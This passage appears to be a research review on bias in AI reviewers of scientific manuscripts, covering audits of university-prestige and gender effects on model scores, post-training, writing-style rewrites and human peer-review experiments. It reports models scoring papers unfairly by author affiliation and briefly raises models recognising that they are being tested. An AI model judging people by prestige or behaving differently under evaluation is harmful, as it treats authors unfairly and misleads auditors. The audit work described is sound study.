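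The universities that contrast most are also in different countries, so the gaps in scores could reflect a country's wealth more than a university's rank. In head-to-head comparisons by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini scored 56 papers higher when they listed MIT than when they listed Midlands State in Zimbabwe, and 10 lower. MIT's advantage was nearly as large over Savannah State, also in the US, at 51 papers to 13. Between MIT and the Technical University of Munich, both highly ranked, the count was 30 to 29. Country therefore can't account for most of this model's gap. Savannah State may signal race as well as rank, but DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B also favoured MIT over Texas A&M–Kingsville, by 37 papers to 19.

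Individual universities can still affect ratings a good deal. Claude 3.5 Haiku rated papers from Nanyang 0.18 points higher than papers from Chulalongkorn, although the economics audit put both universities in the less recognised group. It rated papers from MIT only 0.08 points higher than papers from Nanyang.

Dividing a model's affiliation gap by the difference between its average scores for good and weak papers is one way to adjust for a narrow range of scores. In the economics audit, the models rated papers from the top quarter of the ranked journals 0.27 to 0.61 points above those from the bottom quarter. The gap between elite and other universities was 20 to 35 percent of that difference, depending on the model. Pixtral-Large's average scores for weak and strong groups of papers differed by at most 0.2 points, so its affiliation gap of 0.05 is at least a quarter of the difference. If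 that gap is real, Pixtral-Large was about as sensitive to prestige, relative to quality, as the models in the economics audit.

Llama 3.3 70B gave the economics papers an average of 5.7 out of 6 and still favoured the elite universities, so compression can't explain everything. But because of compression, a small gap in points isn't necessarily a small bias.

Differences between the papers they tested don't explain why Alharbi and the nine-model audit reached opposite conclusions. Both used ICLR submissions, and by the estimates above, his gaps of 0.05 and 0.06 points are larger than those of five of the nine models. However, the nine-model audit may somewhat underestimate its gaps. Macharla Vasu and colleagues state that all their models came out before the ICLR 2025 deadline in autumn 2024, but DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Some of the models could therefore have been trained on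 the papers with their real authors listed, which might have weakened the effect of the false affiliations. This is less likely in Alharbi's audit, because his papers were newer than his models' training data.

The age of the models limits all of these results. None of the audits tests a model from late 2026, and one of the newest models they include, Gemma 3, came out in March 2025. Popov's filename experiment and Leysen and colleagues' study of AI-use statements both used models from autumn 2026. Both found that those models still change their scores in response to labels about where a text came from, but neither varied the author's university.

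## What audits have found on gender

Changing an author's gender usually affects an AI reviewer's score less than changing their university does, and some models favour men while others favour women. In hiring, where researchers have tested newer models on many more cases, most models now slightly favour women.

### Scores for research papers

In the economics audit by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, papers were scored on a scale from 1 to 6. The table shows how much higher they scored under men's names than under women's.

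| Model | Top five men minus top five women | Random male minus random female names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.104 | −0.018 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | +0.065 | +0.028 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.054 | −0.015 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.049 | −0.011 |

The study reports a significant penalty for the famous women in every model except Claude, although Claude's gap was slightly larger than Gemma's or Llama's. With random names, the gaps were at most 0.6 percent of the scale, and three of the four favoured women.

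The first column may reflect the men's greater fame rather than their gender, but a model could also raise women's scores less for the same fame. Compared with random names of the same gender, GPT-4o-mini rated the famous men's papers 0.31 points higher and the famous women's 0.19 points higher. An auditor could separate the two explanations by pairing each woman with a man of similar rank, field and citation count.

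Claude rated papers under random female names just 0.028 points lower than papers under random male names. Compared with the blind condition, the drop was significant for female names (0.081 points) but not for male names (0.053), which can give the misleading impression that only women were penalized.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested Anglo names with affiliations to MIT and the University of Gondar. The table shows the percentage of final-score comparisons that men won minus the percentage they lost, so a negative number means women won more often.

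| Model | MIT, accepted papers | MIT, rejected papers | Gondar, accepted papers | Gondar, rejected papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | −2.5 | +0.8 | +1.6 | −1.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | +0.5 | +1.8 | +0.8 | −0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.4 | +1.0 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Mistral Small | −1.0 | −0.4 | −5.0 | −5.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | +1.8 | +2.2 | +2.7 | +1.8 |
| QwQ 32B | −5.8 | −6.9 | −5.8 | +0.3 |
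| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | +2.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | +5.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −2.2 | −0.4 | −2.6 | −1.4 |

Averaged over the four columns, four models favoured men and five favoured women. In all nine, the average gender preference was smaller than the preference for stronger universities over weaker ones.

Changing the name can affect scores even when one gender has only a small lead overall. The two DeepSeek models gave the man and the woman different scores in about a fifth to a quarter of comparisons, and each scored higher almost equally often. Gender may help on some papers and hurt on others, or any small change to the prompt may alter the model's reasoning and score. If scores changed just as often between two male names, gender would probably not be the reason.

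### An interaction between gender and prestige

Howell and colleagues found little overall effect of gender in GPT-4o-mini. When the model acted as editor, it scored papers with women's names 0.2 percent lower, or about 0.2 points out of 100, a fifth of the prestige penalty. The gap was 0.5 percent in the social sciences and remained significant after correction for multiple tests. When the model acted as reviewer, its scores and rejections did not differ clearly by gender.

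The model's results differed when Howell and colleagues separated the universities by prestige. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the model recommended rejection for women than for men.

| | Women minus men | 95 percent interval | p-value | p-value after Holm's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-prestige universities | +0.6 | 0.0 to 1.2 | 0.041 | 1.00 |
| High-prestige universities | −1.0 | −1.7 to −0.2 | 0.014 | 0.51 |
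| Difference (the interaction) | +1.6 | 0.7 to 2.4 | 0.0006 | 0.013 |

An interaction is a difference between two differences, here 0.6 − (−1.0) = 1.6. It can be significant even when neither part is. The two gender effects have standard errors of about 0.3 and 0.4 points, so each is 2 to 2.5 standard errors from zero. They have opposite signs, so subtracting one from the other adds their sizes. Independent errors don't add up in the same way, and the standard error of the difference is only

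√(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.

The interaction is therefore more than three standard errors from zero. The correction was also stricter for the separate effects, which were in a group of 40 tests, than for the interaction, which was in a group of 20.

The result supports the conclusion that the effect of a woman's name depends on the university, but it doesn't establish that GPT-4o-mini penalizes women at low-prestige universities. The same interaction would appear if the model favoured women only at Harvard and Stanford. A low-prestige affiliation raised rejections by 0.5 points on average, with a rise of about 1.3 points for women and a fall of about 0.3 for men.

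The interaction may not hold more widely. Rejections hardly varied in the physical and social sciences, so most of the interaction probably comes from the three biology papers, and the standard errors don't account for the choice of papers. The nine-model audit also doesn't show the same pattern. Women did worse relative to men at Gondar than at MIT in only four of the nine models, and GPT-4o-mini was not one of them. That comparison isn't exact, since Gondar and MIT differ in much more than prestige.

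### Choosing references

Reviewers also suggest papers for authors to cite. *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026) tested whether authors' gender affects which references a model picks. The study took 660 articles from 22 fields and gave the works they cited all-male or all-female author teams. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku then chose the ten most relevant references from lists of 20, 30 or 48. Each reference appeared at the same place in the list with male authors in one request and female authors in another, so the study could compare the model's choices for the same reference under both genders.

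GPT-4o favoured men whenever the list of papers was unbalanced by gender. When men were the minority, it picked their papers about 9 percent more often than it picked women's papers when women were an equally small minority. The two Claude models favoured whichever gender was more common in the list, by about 3 to 6 percent. An instruction to ignore gender reduced these gaps only modestly.

When half the references had male authors and half had female ones, none of the models showed a significant gap. If GPT-4o simply preferred men, the preference should have appeared in the balanced list too, so the mix of names in the list seems to matter as well as the names themselves. The study also notes that many of the references were old enough to be in the models' training data, possibly with their real authors.

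### Newer models in hiring

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) is the largest of the recent hiring audits. It used about 6,000 real job postings and asked 13 models whether to offer each candidate a phone interview, yes or no. Each model judged 48,048 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was a man's or a woman's. The table shows men's lead in percentage points for seven of the models.

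| Model | Men's lead | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +1.92 | 1.71 to 2.13 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.85 | −2.04 to −1.65 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.11 | −0.14 to 0.35 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −5.80 | −6.12 to −5.48 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.41 | −0.59 to −0.23 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −2.12 | −2.41 to −1.82 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.18 | −0.34 to −0.03 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model that clearly favoured men. Ten of the other twelve favoured women, and two had no clear gap. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between model generations, but only one model represents the older generation. There is better evidence that the advantage for women has since shrunk. It was much smaller in the later OpenAI and Anthropic models than in GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and it averaged only 0.3 points in the four models released in 2026.

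The effect sizes are not strictly comparable because some models were much stricter than others. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91 percent of candidates, while Claude 3 Haiku accepted 25 percent.

Two other studies also found a bias in favor of women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models on Japanese résumés, and four of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave significantly higher scores to résumés with women's names. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were on average 14 percent more likely to hire women than otherwise identical men. With one prompt designed to reduce bias, LLaMA 13B was up to three times as likely to hire the woman.

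Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, had 18 models rate applications for jobs, loans and rental housing from 0 to 100. The prompts stated each applicant's gender, race and education in words. Women scored 0.37 points higher than men for jobs, 0.53 for loans and 0.72 for housing.

White men without degrees had the lowest average score of eight groups in all three settings. For jobs, they scored 3.66 points below Black women with degrees, the highest-scoring group. The separate effects of gender (0.37), race (1.14) and a degree (2.13) add up to 3.64, nearly the whole gap. The models therefore don't seem to penalize the combination itself, and gender accounts for only about a tenth of the gap.

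The task also affects the result. Five of the studies above tested GPT-4o-mini, and the direction of its gender gap differed among them.

| Task for GPT-4o-mini | Who did better |
|---|---|
| Rating economics papers, random names | Women, by 0.02 points out of 6 |
| Rating machine learning papers | Women, by 0.4 to 2.6 percentage points of comparisons |
| Scoring *PNAS* papers as editor | Men, by 0.2 percent |
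| Choosing references | Men, by about 1 to 4 percent, mostly not significant |
| Selecting job candidates | Women, by 1.85 percentage points |

The hiring results are therefore a weak guide to how the same models would treat manuscripts.

### Has training corrected gender but not prestige?

Howell and colleagues suggest that developers have reduced or reversed gender gaps by training models against demographic bias, but have not made a comparable correction for prestige. Macharla Vasu and colleagues similarly suggest that some models favour women because this training overcompensates. Both explanations concern post-training, in which developers take a model that has learned to predict text and teach it to follow instructions and behave acceptably.

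The most direct evidence comes from hiring. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten models before and after post-training, using profiles that stated gender explicitly. Post-training increased women's advantage by 396 percent. By the paper's estimates, the models selected women about 3 percent more often than otherwise identical men before post-training and about 13 percent more often after it.

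This supports the idea that post-training changes how models treat gender, but not that it corrected a preference for men, because the models already slightly favoured women before post-training. Post-training also increased the weight on every qualification by 235 to 352 percent. Relative to those qualifications, women's advantage grew by only 10 to 48 percent. Much of the change may have come from models learning to respond to everything in a profile, which in a manuscript would include the university.

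Other results from the same study fit the proposed explanation better. Post-training increased the penalty for disabled candidates. The researchers examined the safety training data of OLMo 3, an open model, and found 34 percent less material advocating equality for disabled people than for women. If models improve mainly on the forms of bias covered in their training data, they might well keep a preference for prestigious universities. Nobody seems to have counted how often university prestige comes up in such data, though OLMo 3's training data are public.

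Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked successive versions of OLMo 3 to write about workers whose gender the prompt did not specify. The odds that the model made the worker a woman were 2.3 times as high after the first stage of post-training as before it, and 3.1 times as high after the last. Post-training made women more common in the stories but did not remove the model's stereotypes linking gender to particular jobs. A similar effect may explain why Howell and colleagues found a large gender gap in the CVs that GPT-4.1-nano invented but little in the reviews, although a different model wrote the reviews.

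In the nine-model audit, the largest gaps in expected scores favoured women. For accepted papers at Gondar, Mistral Small gave the woman a higher expected score in 54 percent of comparisons and the man in 36 percent. No model favoured men by more than 6 percentage points. Expected scores might reveal a preference for men that post-training had only hidden, but they also come from the model after post-training, so they can't show what it preferred before.

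Gao and colleagues report that racial and gender gaps are correlated across models, which would fit a common cause in training. Calculated from their published figures, however, the correlation falls from about 0.3 to −0.07 when GPT-3.5-turbo is excluded.

A simpler explanation for the small gender gaps is that models barely register the author's gender. The author line names the university, but the model has to infer gender from a first name, which may have little influence in a long manuscript. GPT-4o-mini's hiring results show that it can infer gender from a name and respond to it, at least in a short profile. There may also never have been much of a gender gap in manuscript scores to correct. Men's and women's scores could still differ because of the papers themselves. Kousha and Thelwall (2026) examined such differences in *Does ChatGPT score research quality differently by gender?*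 by withholding the authors' details.

The claim about prestige is the least tested part of the explanation, because none of the audits measured a model's affiliation gap before and after post-training. OLMo 3 would suit such a test, since its developer has released the model at each stage. The explanations predict different results, so an auditor could compare them by giving every version of the model the same manuscripts, with men's and women's names each paired with both strong and weak universities. Half the copies of the manuscripts would show only the name, and the other half would add a short author note containing "he" or "she".

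| Explanation | Gender gap before post-training | Gender gap after post-training | Affiliation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training corrected gender only | Favours men | Near zero or favours women, even with the pronoun | Similar before and after |
| Models barely register gender from names | Appears only with the pronoun | Appears only with the pronoun | Present before and after |
| There was no gender gap to correct | Near zero with either cue | Near zero with either cue | Present before and after |
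| Training strengthens responses to everything | Small | Larger, in the same direction | Larger after |

The auditor would first have to check that the earliest version can tell good papers from bad ones. The models in Wang and colleagues' study hardly responded to qualifications before post-training, so their small gender gaps may only mean that they couldn't do the task. Putting a few example reviews in the prompt might help. Dividing each version's gender gap by the difference between its average scores for accepted and rejected papers would make the stages easier to compare. The auditor should also check whether the pronoun makes the model more likely to recognize that it is being tested.

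## Differences in the writing that a name swap cannot test

A name swap leaves the text of a manuscript unchanged, but real papers by men and women, or by authors at rich and poor universities, tend to differ in topic, method, English and citations. An AI reviewer that ignores names can still give one group lower scores because of these differences.

### Direct and systemic discrimination

Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024), in *Systemic Discrimination*, separate the effect of group membership from the effects of earlier discrimination. Direct discrimination, which correspondence studies measure, occurs when an evaluator treats people from different groups differently even though everything else the evaluator sees about them is the same. Systemic discrimination occurs when discrimination in other decisions has changed what the evaluator sees, so that one group does worse even if the evaluator ignores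 group membership. Total discrimination combines the two and is the difference in outcomes between equally qualified people from different groups.

An earlier version of the paper by Bohren and colleagues gives the example of *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a US Supreme Court case about a company that required a high school diploma for transfers between jobs. Black and White employees with the same education had the same chance of a transfer, so there was no direct discrimination. But Black employees were less likely to have a diploma, partly because of discrimination in schools, and the jobs could be done without one. A correspondence study would have missed this problem because it would have given both groups the same education.

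The researcher has to choose what "equally qualified" means. If it means that two authors have written the same text, a name swap measures all the discrimination. If it means that they have the same results, differences in how they write up those results also contribute to it. If it means equal ability at the start of a career, differences in funding and training contribute as well. A gap that results from authors preferring different topics is not systemic discrimination in Bohren and colleagues' sense.

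Bohren and colleagues measured both kinds of discrimination in an experiment with recommendation letters. They gave a language model identical résumés under male and female names and had it write a letter for each candidate. One letter described Jacob as "self-driven", and another described Mary as "diligent". The researchers then asked 296 hiring managers to rate candidates, using three versions of the materials.

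| Version | Name | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| A | Male | Written for a man |
| B | Female | Same as A, with the name and pronouns changed |
| C | Female | Written for a woman |

The managers rated candidates in versions A and B about equally likely to be hired, but rated version C 0.29 standard deviations below A and 0.27 below B. Nearly all of the gap between A and C therefore came from the letter. A name swap would not have detected this effect because it compares only A and B.

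### A reviewer with no name gap

The same thing can happen with manuscripts. Suppose two groups of authors do equally good research, but group A more often describes its findings confidently. An AI reviewer gives every confidently worded paper a 7 and every cautiously worded one a 6, whatever name is on the paper.

| | Confident papers (score 7) | Cautious papers (score 6) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
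| Group A | 80% | 20% | 6.8 |
| Group B | 30% | 70% | 6.3 |

If an auditor puts a group B name on a group A paper, the score doesn't change, so the name gap is zero for every paper, but the total gap is still 0.5 points. A journal that accepts only papers that score a 7 would take 80 percent of group A's papers and 30 percent of group B's, with or without the names.

The reviewer would produce the same scores if the cautious papers had weaker evidence and deserved a 6, so an auditor who sees only the scores can't tell these two cases apart.

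### Scores for British research articles

Kousha and Thelwall faced this problem in August 2026, when they compared ChatGPT's scores for articles by men and women. They used 89,744 journal articles from the Research Excellence Framework 2021, the UK's national assessment of university research. ChatGPT scored the articles' originality, significance and rigour from their titles and abstracts alone, using the assessment's scale from 1 to 4. They inferred each first author's gender from the first name and excluded articles with ambiguous names, which left 35,062 articles with female first authors and 54,682 with male ones.

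In most fields, articles with male first authors had slightly higher average scores from both ChatGPT and the human assessors. ChatGPT's scores vary much less than human ones, so Kousha and Thelwall compared ranks within each field. In 23 of the 34 fields, men's articles fared better than women's when ChatGPT's ranking replaced the human one. The difference was statistically significant in 13 fields, and 11 of those favoured men. Chance alone would produce about two significant results in 34 tests, so the pattern is probably real, although Kousha and Thelwall describe the differences as generally small.

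They found that the complexity of the abstracts was unlikely to explain it. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026), by the same researchers, had linked more complex abstracts to higher ChatGPT scores. But women's abstracts were more complex than men's in 20 of the 34 fields, which should have helped women in those fields.

This doesn't rule out other differences in style, because the measure of complexity uses only sentence length and syllables per word. Such measures can miss a lot. In the letters experiment, Bohren and colleagues adjusted for four measured traits of the language, including references to ability and leadership, and the gap barely shrank, even though the letters had caused nearly all of it.

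Looking only at solo-authored articles avoids treating a team's paper as the work of its first author. Kousha and Thelwall found no clear gender pattern in solo articles in the social sciences. In the arts and humanities, women did better in nine of ten fields, though none of the differences was significant. The sciences, where ChatGPT had favoured men most, had too few solo articles for a useful test.

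Several explanations for the pattern remain. After adjusting for field and year, men's articles had more citations in 21 of the 34 fields, which matches part of the pattern. Earlier studies found that ChatGPT gives higher scores to statistical and experimental work than to surveys, and that women in some fields use interviews and other qualitative methods more often than men. ChatGPT may also have recognised some of the authors, since all the articles came out before 2021.

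The comparison with human scores has another weakness. The organisers destroyed the scores for individual articles, so Kousha and Thelwall gave each article the average score of the department that submitted it. If both the assessors and ChatGPT rated men's articles slightly higher within every department, the averages would hide the assessors' preference but not ChatGPT's. ChatGPT would then seem to have introduced a gap that was also present in the assessors' original scores.

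Individual scores would fix that problem but still wouldn't separate bias from real differences in quality. If ChatGPT ranked men's articles higher than the assessors did, it might be overrating them, or the assessors might have underrated them. Finding out which is true would require a measure of quality independent of both ChatGPT and the assessors.

### Rewriting papers in a different style

To isolate the effect of writing style, an auditor can rewrite one paper in several styles. Matching real papers doesn't isolate it, because two papers with different English also report different research.

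Rewriting a paper can't isolate the effect of its topic or method, since an interview study rewritten as an experiment is a different study. Topic can matter a good deal, at least to human reviewers. *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to search 15,645 reviews of computational linguistics papers for unfair comments about the language a paper studied, such as asking for Japanese data in a paper explicitly about Korean. It found such comments, mostly negative, in 14.8 percent of reviews of papers on a single language other than English, compared with 0.4 percent for papers on English.

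In October 2026, Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested the effect of style by having Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, half of them accepted and half rejected. One pair of versions imitated native and non-native English. The non-native version had a narrower vocabulary and less varied sentences, but no grammatical errors. In the other pair, the confident version used more words like "clearly", and the cautious version used more hedges like "may" and "appears". Six AI reviewers read each version separately and scored it from 1 to 10.

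The table shows the percentage of papers for which the first version scored higher minus the percentage for which it scored lower. The last column shows the difference in average scores.

| Reviewer | Native over non-native | Confident over cautious | Confident minus cautious, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +3 | +12 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −2 | +34 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +1 | +9 | 0.2 |
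| Gemma 3 | +5 | +43 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 VL | +2 | +26 | 0.3 |
| GLM 4.7 | +3 | +36 | 0.8 |

All six reviewers significantly preferred the confident versions. With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 21.0 percent of the papers only in the confident version and 2.8 percent only in the cautious one.

Most of this effect seems to come from reviewers penalizing hedging rather than rewarding confidence. The cautious versions contained 13.6 hedges per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the original papers and 0.8 in the confident versions. All six reviewers scored the cautious versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly above them. Two real groups of authors would probably differ much less in how often they hedge, so the gap between their scores would be smaller than the one in the table.

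None of the differences between native and non-native English was significant. For the four reviewers whose scores vary least between runs, 504 papers are enough to detect an average gap of about 0.09 points, so any effect of these rewrites on their scores is probably small. The reviewers could still detect the difference in English. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues told three of them to give substantial weight to linguistic style, they favoured the native version 2.2 to 6.8 times as often as the non-native one. Even without that instruction, the reviewers praised the presentation of the native versions slightly more often in their written reviews.

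This is good news for authors who write correct but plain English. It is weaker evidence about papers with grammatical errors, which the experiment excluded. About two-thirds of the sentences in the non-native versions were also unchanged, and the versions reflect Claude's idea of how second-language authors write.

Evidence on human reviewers points to a larger disadvantage. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Politzer-Ahles and colleagues, which found preliminary evidence that reviewers rate the same abstract lower when its English is less native-like. Barkhordar and colleagues cite a study by Lepp and Smith in which ICLR reviewers were especially critical of the writing of authors from countries where English is less widely spoken.

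### Checking a rewrite

A rewrite tests style fairly only if the science stays the same, which is hard to judge when the rewrite changes the hedging. "The method improves accuracy" and "the method may improve accuracy" are different claims, so a reviewer who gives the second less credit may be reading it correctly.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues illustrate their rewrites with passages from their own paper, and the confident version of one passage changes its meaning. The original says that a rewrite "should preserve" the scientific content, but the new version says that it "preserves" the content, which turns a requirement into a statement of fact.

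Automatic checks can miss such changes. One of the researchers' measures of similarity in meaning gave the cautious versions 0.998 out of 1, even though they had nine times as many hedges as the originals. A stricter measure of factual consistency gave them 0.895, the lowest of the four kinds of rewrite. Another language model used as the judge may also respond to style. *Judging a Review by its Cover* (2026) tested 29 automated measures of peer review quality on 4,044 rewrites that kept the reviews' meaning, and found that many of them partly reward presentation.

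Human judges who know the field are therefore worth the cost, at least for a sample of papers. They should compare matching passages without knowing which is the original, and say whether both make the same claims with the same strength. The auditor can plant a few real changes, such as a deleted limitation, to see how many the judges catch. A separate group should rate the quality of whole papers, with each person seeing only one version, because anyone who sees both will notice what changed. In *Review Arcade* (2026), superficial AI edits raised the AI review score of 36 percent of papers. The paper also calls for human reviewers to assess both versions.

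The judges should rate clarity separately. If they find one version harder to follow, a lower score for it may be justified, since review forms often ask about clarity. The auditor must then decide whether clarity is part of the quality the audit holds fixed.

AI reviewers may also favour any text that an AI has rewritten, and a placebo paraphrase controls for this. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers scored AI-written papers above human-written ones, although the papers also differed in content. To make the placebo, the model that rewrites the paper in more native-like English also rewrites the original with instructions to keep its style. Suppose the original scores 6.0, the placebo 6.2 and the more native-like version 6.5. The change in English then accounts for 0.3 points of the 0.5-point gain, and the rewriting itself for the other 0.2.

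The auditor can also find out how much of a gap between groups comes from style by having a model rewrite every paper in the same neutral style and then measuring the gap again. In the example of the confident and cautious authors, the 0.5-point gap would disappear if the papers differed only in wording. It would remain if the reviewer had scored the cautious papers lower because their evidence was weaker.

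Kunievsky and Pertusi (2026), in *Content vs. Form*, applied a version of this method to 20,759 American school essays. Students from better-off families scored 0.67 points higher on a 1-to-6 scale. The researchers attributed 69 percent of the gap to content, 26 percent to style and 5 percent to differences in how graders scored the two groups. But a statistical model trained on the original grades, not a human grader, predicted the scores of the rewritten essays. GPT-4o both rewrote the essays and checked that their content was unchanged.

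The method also assumes that rewriting affects both groups equally. Kunievsky and Pertusi test this by comparing several styles of rewrite. If changing from a plain to a formal style adds 0.5 points to one group's papers and only 0.2 to the other's, the auditor can't rely on the split between style and content.

An auditor could avoid AI rewriting by giving researchers from both groups the same results, tables and figures and asking each to write an abstract. The abstracts would contain the differences that occur in practice, including ones that nobody thought to put in a rewriting prompt. The auditor could then submit them under matched and swapped names, as in the letters experiment, to measure the effects of the name and the writing separately. Each researcher would also choose which findings to emphasise, so the comparison would measure the effect of the whole write-up, not just its style.

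## What a gap means, and how it compares with human reviewers

Human reviewers can also favour well-known authors and universities, so whether an AI reviewer would make peer review less fair depends on how its gap compares with theirs. Experiments on people have found effects ranging from almost none for a university's name to very large for a famous author's name. Researchers also disagree about whether a gap shows prejudice or a reasonable guess about the paper.

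### Experiments on human reviewers

The best-known early experiment is Peters and Ceci (1982), *Peer-review practices of psychological journals*. They took 12 published articles by psychologists at prestigious American departments and replaced the names and institutions with invented ones, such as the Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential. They resubmitted each article to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. Three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed the resubmissions, which left nine articles under review. The journals rejected eight of them, often citing "serious methodological flaws".

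Peters and Ceci didn't resubmit any articles under the original names for comparison, so the invented names may not have caused all these rejections. Peer review is also inconsistent. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) cites an experiment at NIPS, a machine learning conference, suggesting that a second round of selection would accept only 38 to 64 percent of the papers accepted in the first. Even if each of nine papers had only a 38 percent chance of being accepted again, there would be only a 9 percent chance of eight or more being rejected, but a psychology journal may be less consistent than that.

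Later experiments compared reviewers who could see authors' names with those who couldn't. For two years, the *American Economic Review* hid the author of every other paper it received. Blank (1991), in *The Effects of Double-Blind versus Single-Blind Reviewing*, found that this lowered acceptance rates and made referees more critical. Authors at the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked universities did about as well either way, but those at near-top universities and those outside academia did worse when referees couldn't see their names. Snodgrass, in *Single- Versus Double-Blind Reviewing*, reports that the acceptance rate fell by more than 7 percentage points in some groups. Howell and colleagues cite this trial as evidence that blinding hurts authors at top-ranked institutions, but Blank found little effect on them.

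At WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, Tomkins and colleagues assigned each of 500 submissions to two reviewers who could see the authors and two who couldn't. They used the blind reviewers' scores to measure each paper's quality. At the same measured quality, the odds of a positive review from someone who saw the authors were 1.58 times as high for papers from top universities, 1.63 times as high for papers by famous authors and 2.10 times as high for papers from leading companies. Multiplying the odds by 1.58 raises a 30 percent chance of a positive review to about 40 percent.

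This method can find bias where there is none, as Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019) show in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*. One reason is that two blind reviews measure quality imprecisely. If papers from top universities really are better, the blind scores capture only part of the difference, and the analysis attributes the rest to the university's name. The two blind scores had a correlation of 0.38, which means that about 55 percent of the variation in their average reflects quality and the rest is noise:

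2 × 0.38 / (1 + 0.38) ≈ 0.55.

About 45 percent of any real difference in quality would then look like bias. But on this rough calculation, papers from top universities would have to be about 0.9 standard deviations better to explain the whole university effect. That is a large gap for a group as broad as the top 50, so imprecise measurement probably explains only part of the effect.

The largest effect comes from *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022). A journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. The manuscript showed Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither. The table covers reviewers whose invitation named no author, so the name couldn't affect who agreed to review.

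| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65.4% | 24.8% | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| None | 110 | 48.2% | 28.2% | 21.8% | 1.8% |
| Smith | 102 | 22.6% | 18.6% | 38.2% | 20.6% |

Reviewers were nearly three times as likely to recommend rejection under Inoua's name as under Smith's. But the experiment used only one paper and one pair of names, so it can't show how much the effect varies. The names may also suggest different ethnic backgrounds, and the reviewers knew their reports were part of a study, though not what it was about.

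By contrast, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) found almost no effect of affiliation in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review of abstracts*. They asked 4,147 scientists in six fields to rate abstracts labelled as coming from a high-status American university, a lower-status American one or a lower-status one abroad. The combined results ruled out an average difference of more than about 0.28 points on a scale from 4 to 20. Snodgrass describes an older experiment with 68 volunteer reviewers that also found no significant effect of institutional prestige.

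These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Huber and colleagues. A Nobel laureate's name is a much stronger cue than a university's, and AI reviewers also respond more to famous names. Nielsen and colleagues asked participants to rate an abstract in a survey, where the ratings had no consequences, and they acknowledge that the effect could be larger in real reviews.

Prestige may also matter less once a reviewer has reached a judgement. At the ITCS 2023 computer science conference, reviewers scored each paper before learning who wrote it, and could then change the score. *The role of author identities in peer review* (Shah, 2023) reports that 7.1 percent of reviews changed their overall score, and that the changes were not significantly related to the rank of the authors' institutions. Reviewers may have been reluctant to revise a finished review.

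### Gender in human reviews

The evidence on gender is mixed, but most studies find little or no gap. Blank found no significant difference in how blinding affected men and women. In Tomkins and colleagues' experiment, papers with a female author had 22% lower odds of a positive review. This difference was not statistically significant, but the penalty became significant when they combined their result with those of earlier experiments. Howell and colleagues cite an analysis of 145 journals by Squazzoni and colleagues that found no systematic disadvantage for women in reviewers' ratings or editors' decisions. That analysis compared different papers by men and women, so it could miss a penalty if the women's papers were better.

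Name swaps avoid that problem. In a 1968 experiment by Goldberg, students rated identical essays higher under men's names. Snodgrass reports that a later review of more than a hundred similar studies found a negligible average difference. About 73 percent of the studies found no significant effect, 20 percent favoured the man and 7 percent favoured the woman.

*Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, which had 530 conference submissions reviewed with and without author names, found that male first authors received slightly higher ratings even when reviewers couldn't see the names. Those reviewers couldn't have been responding to a name unless they guessed who the authors were. The difference could come from the text of the submissions, in which case swapping the names wouldn't reveal it.

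### People and models on the same submissions

The closest thing to a direct comparison is Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Who Pays for Open Review?*, which examined more than 18,000 submissions to the ICLR 2026 conference. ICLR hides authors' names, but a reviewer can often find them if the paper is already online. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared papers that had appeared on arXiv before reviewing began with papers that had not. Ratings rose with the reputation of the authors' institutions in both groups, but more steeply for papers already online. The extra rise from the least to the most prestigious institutions was 0.06 to 0.19 points on a 0-to-10 scale, depending on how the researchers combined the authors' reputations. The smallest estimate, based on the first author alone, was not statistically significant.

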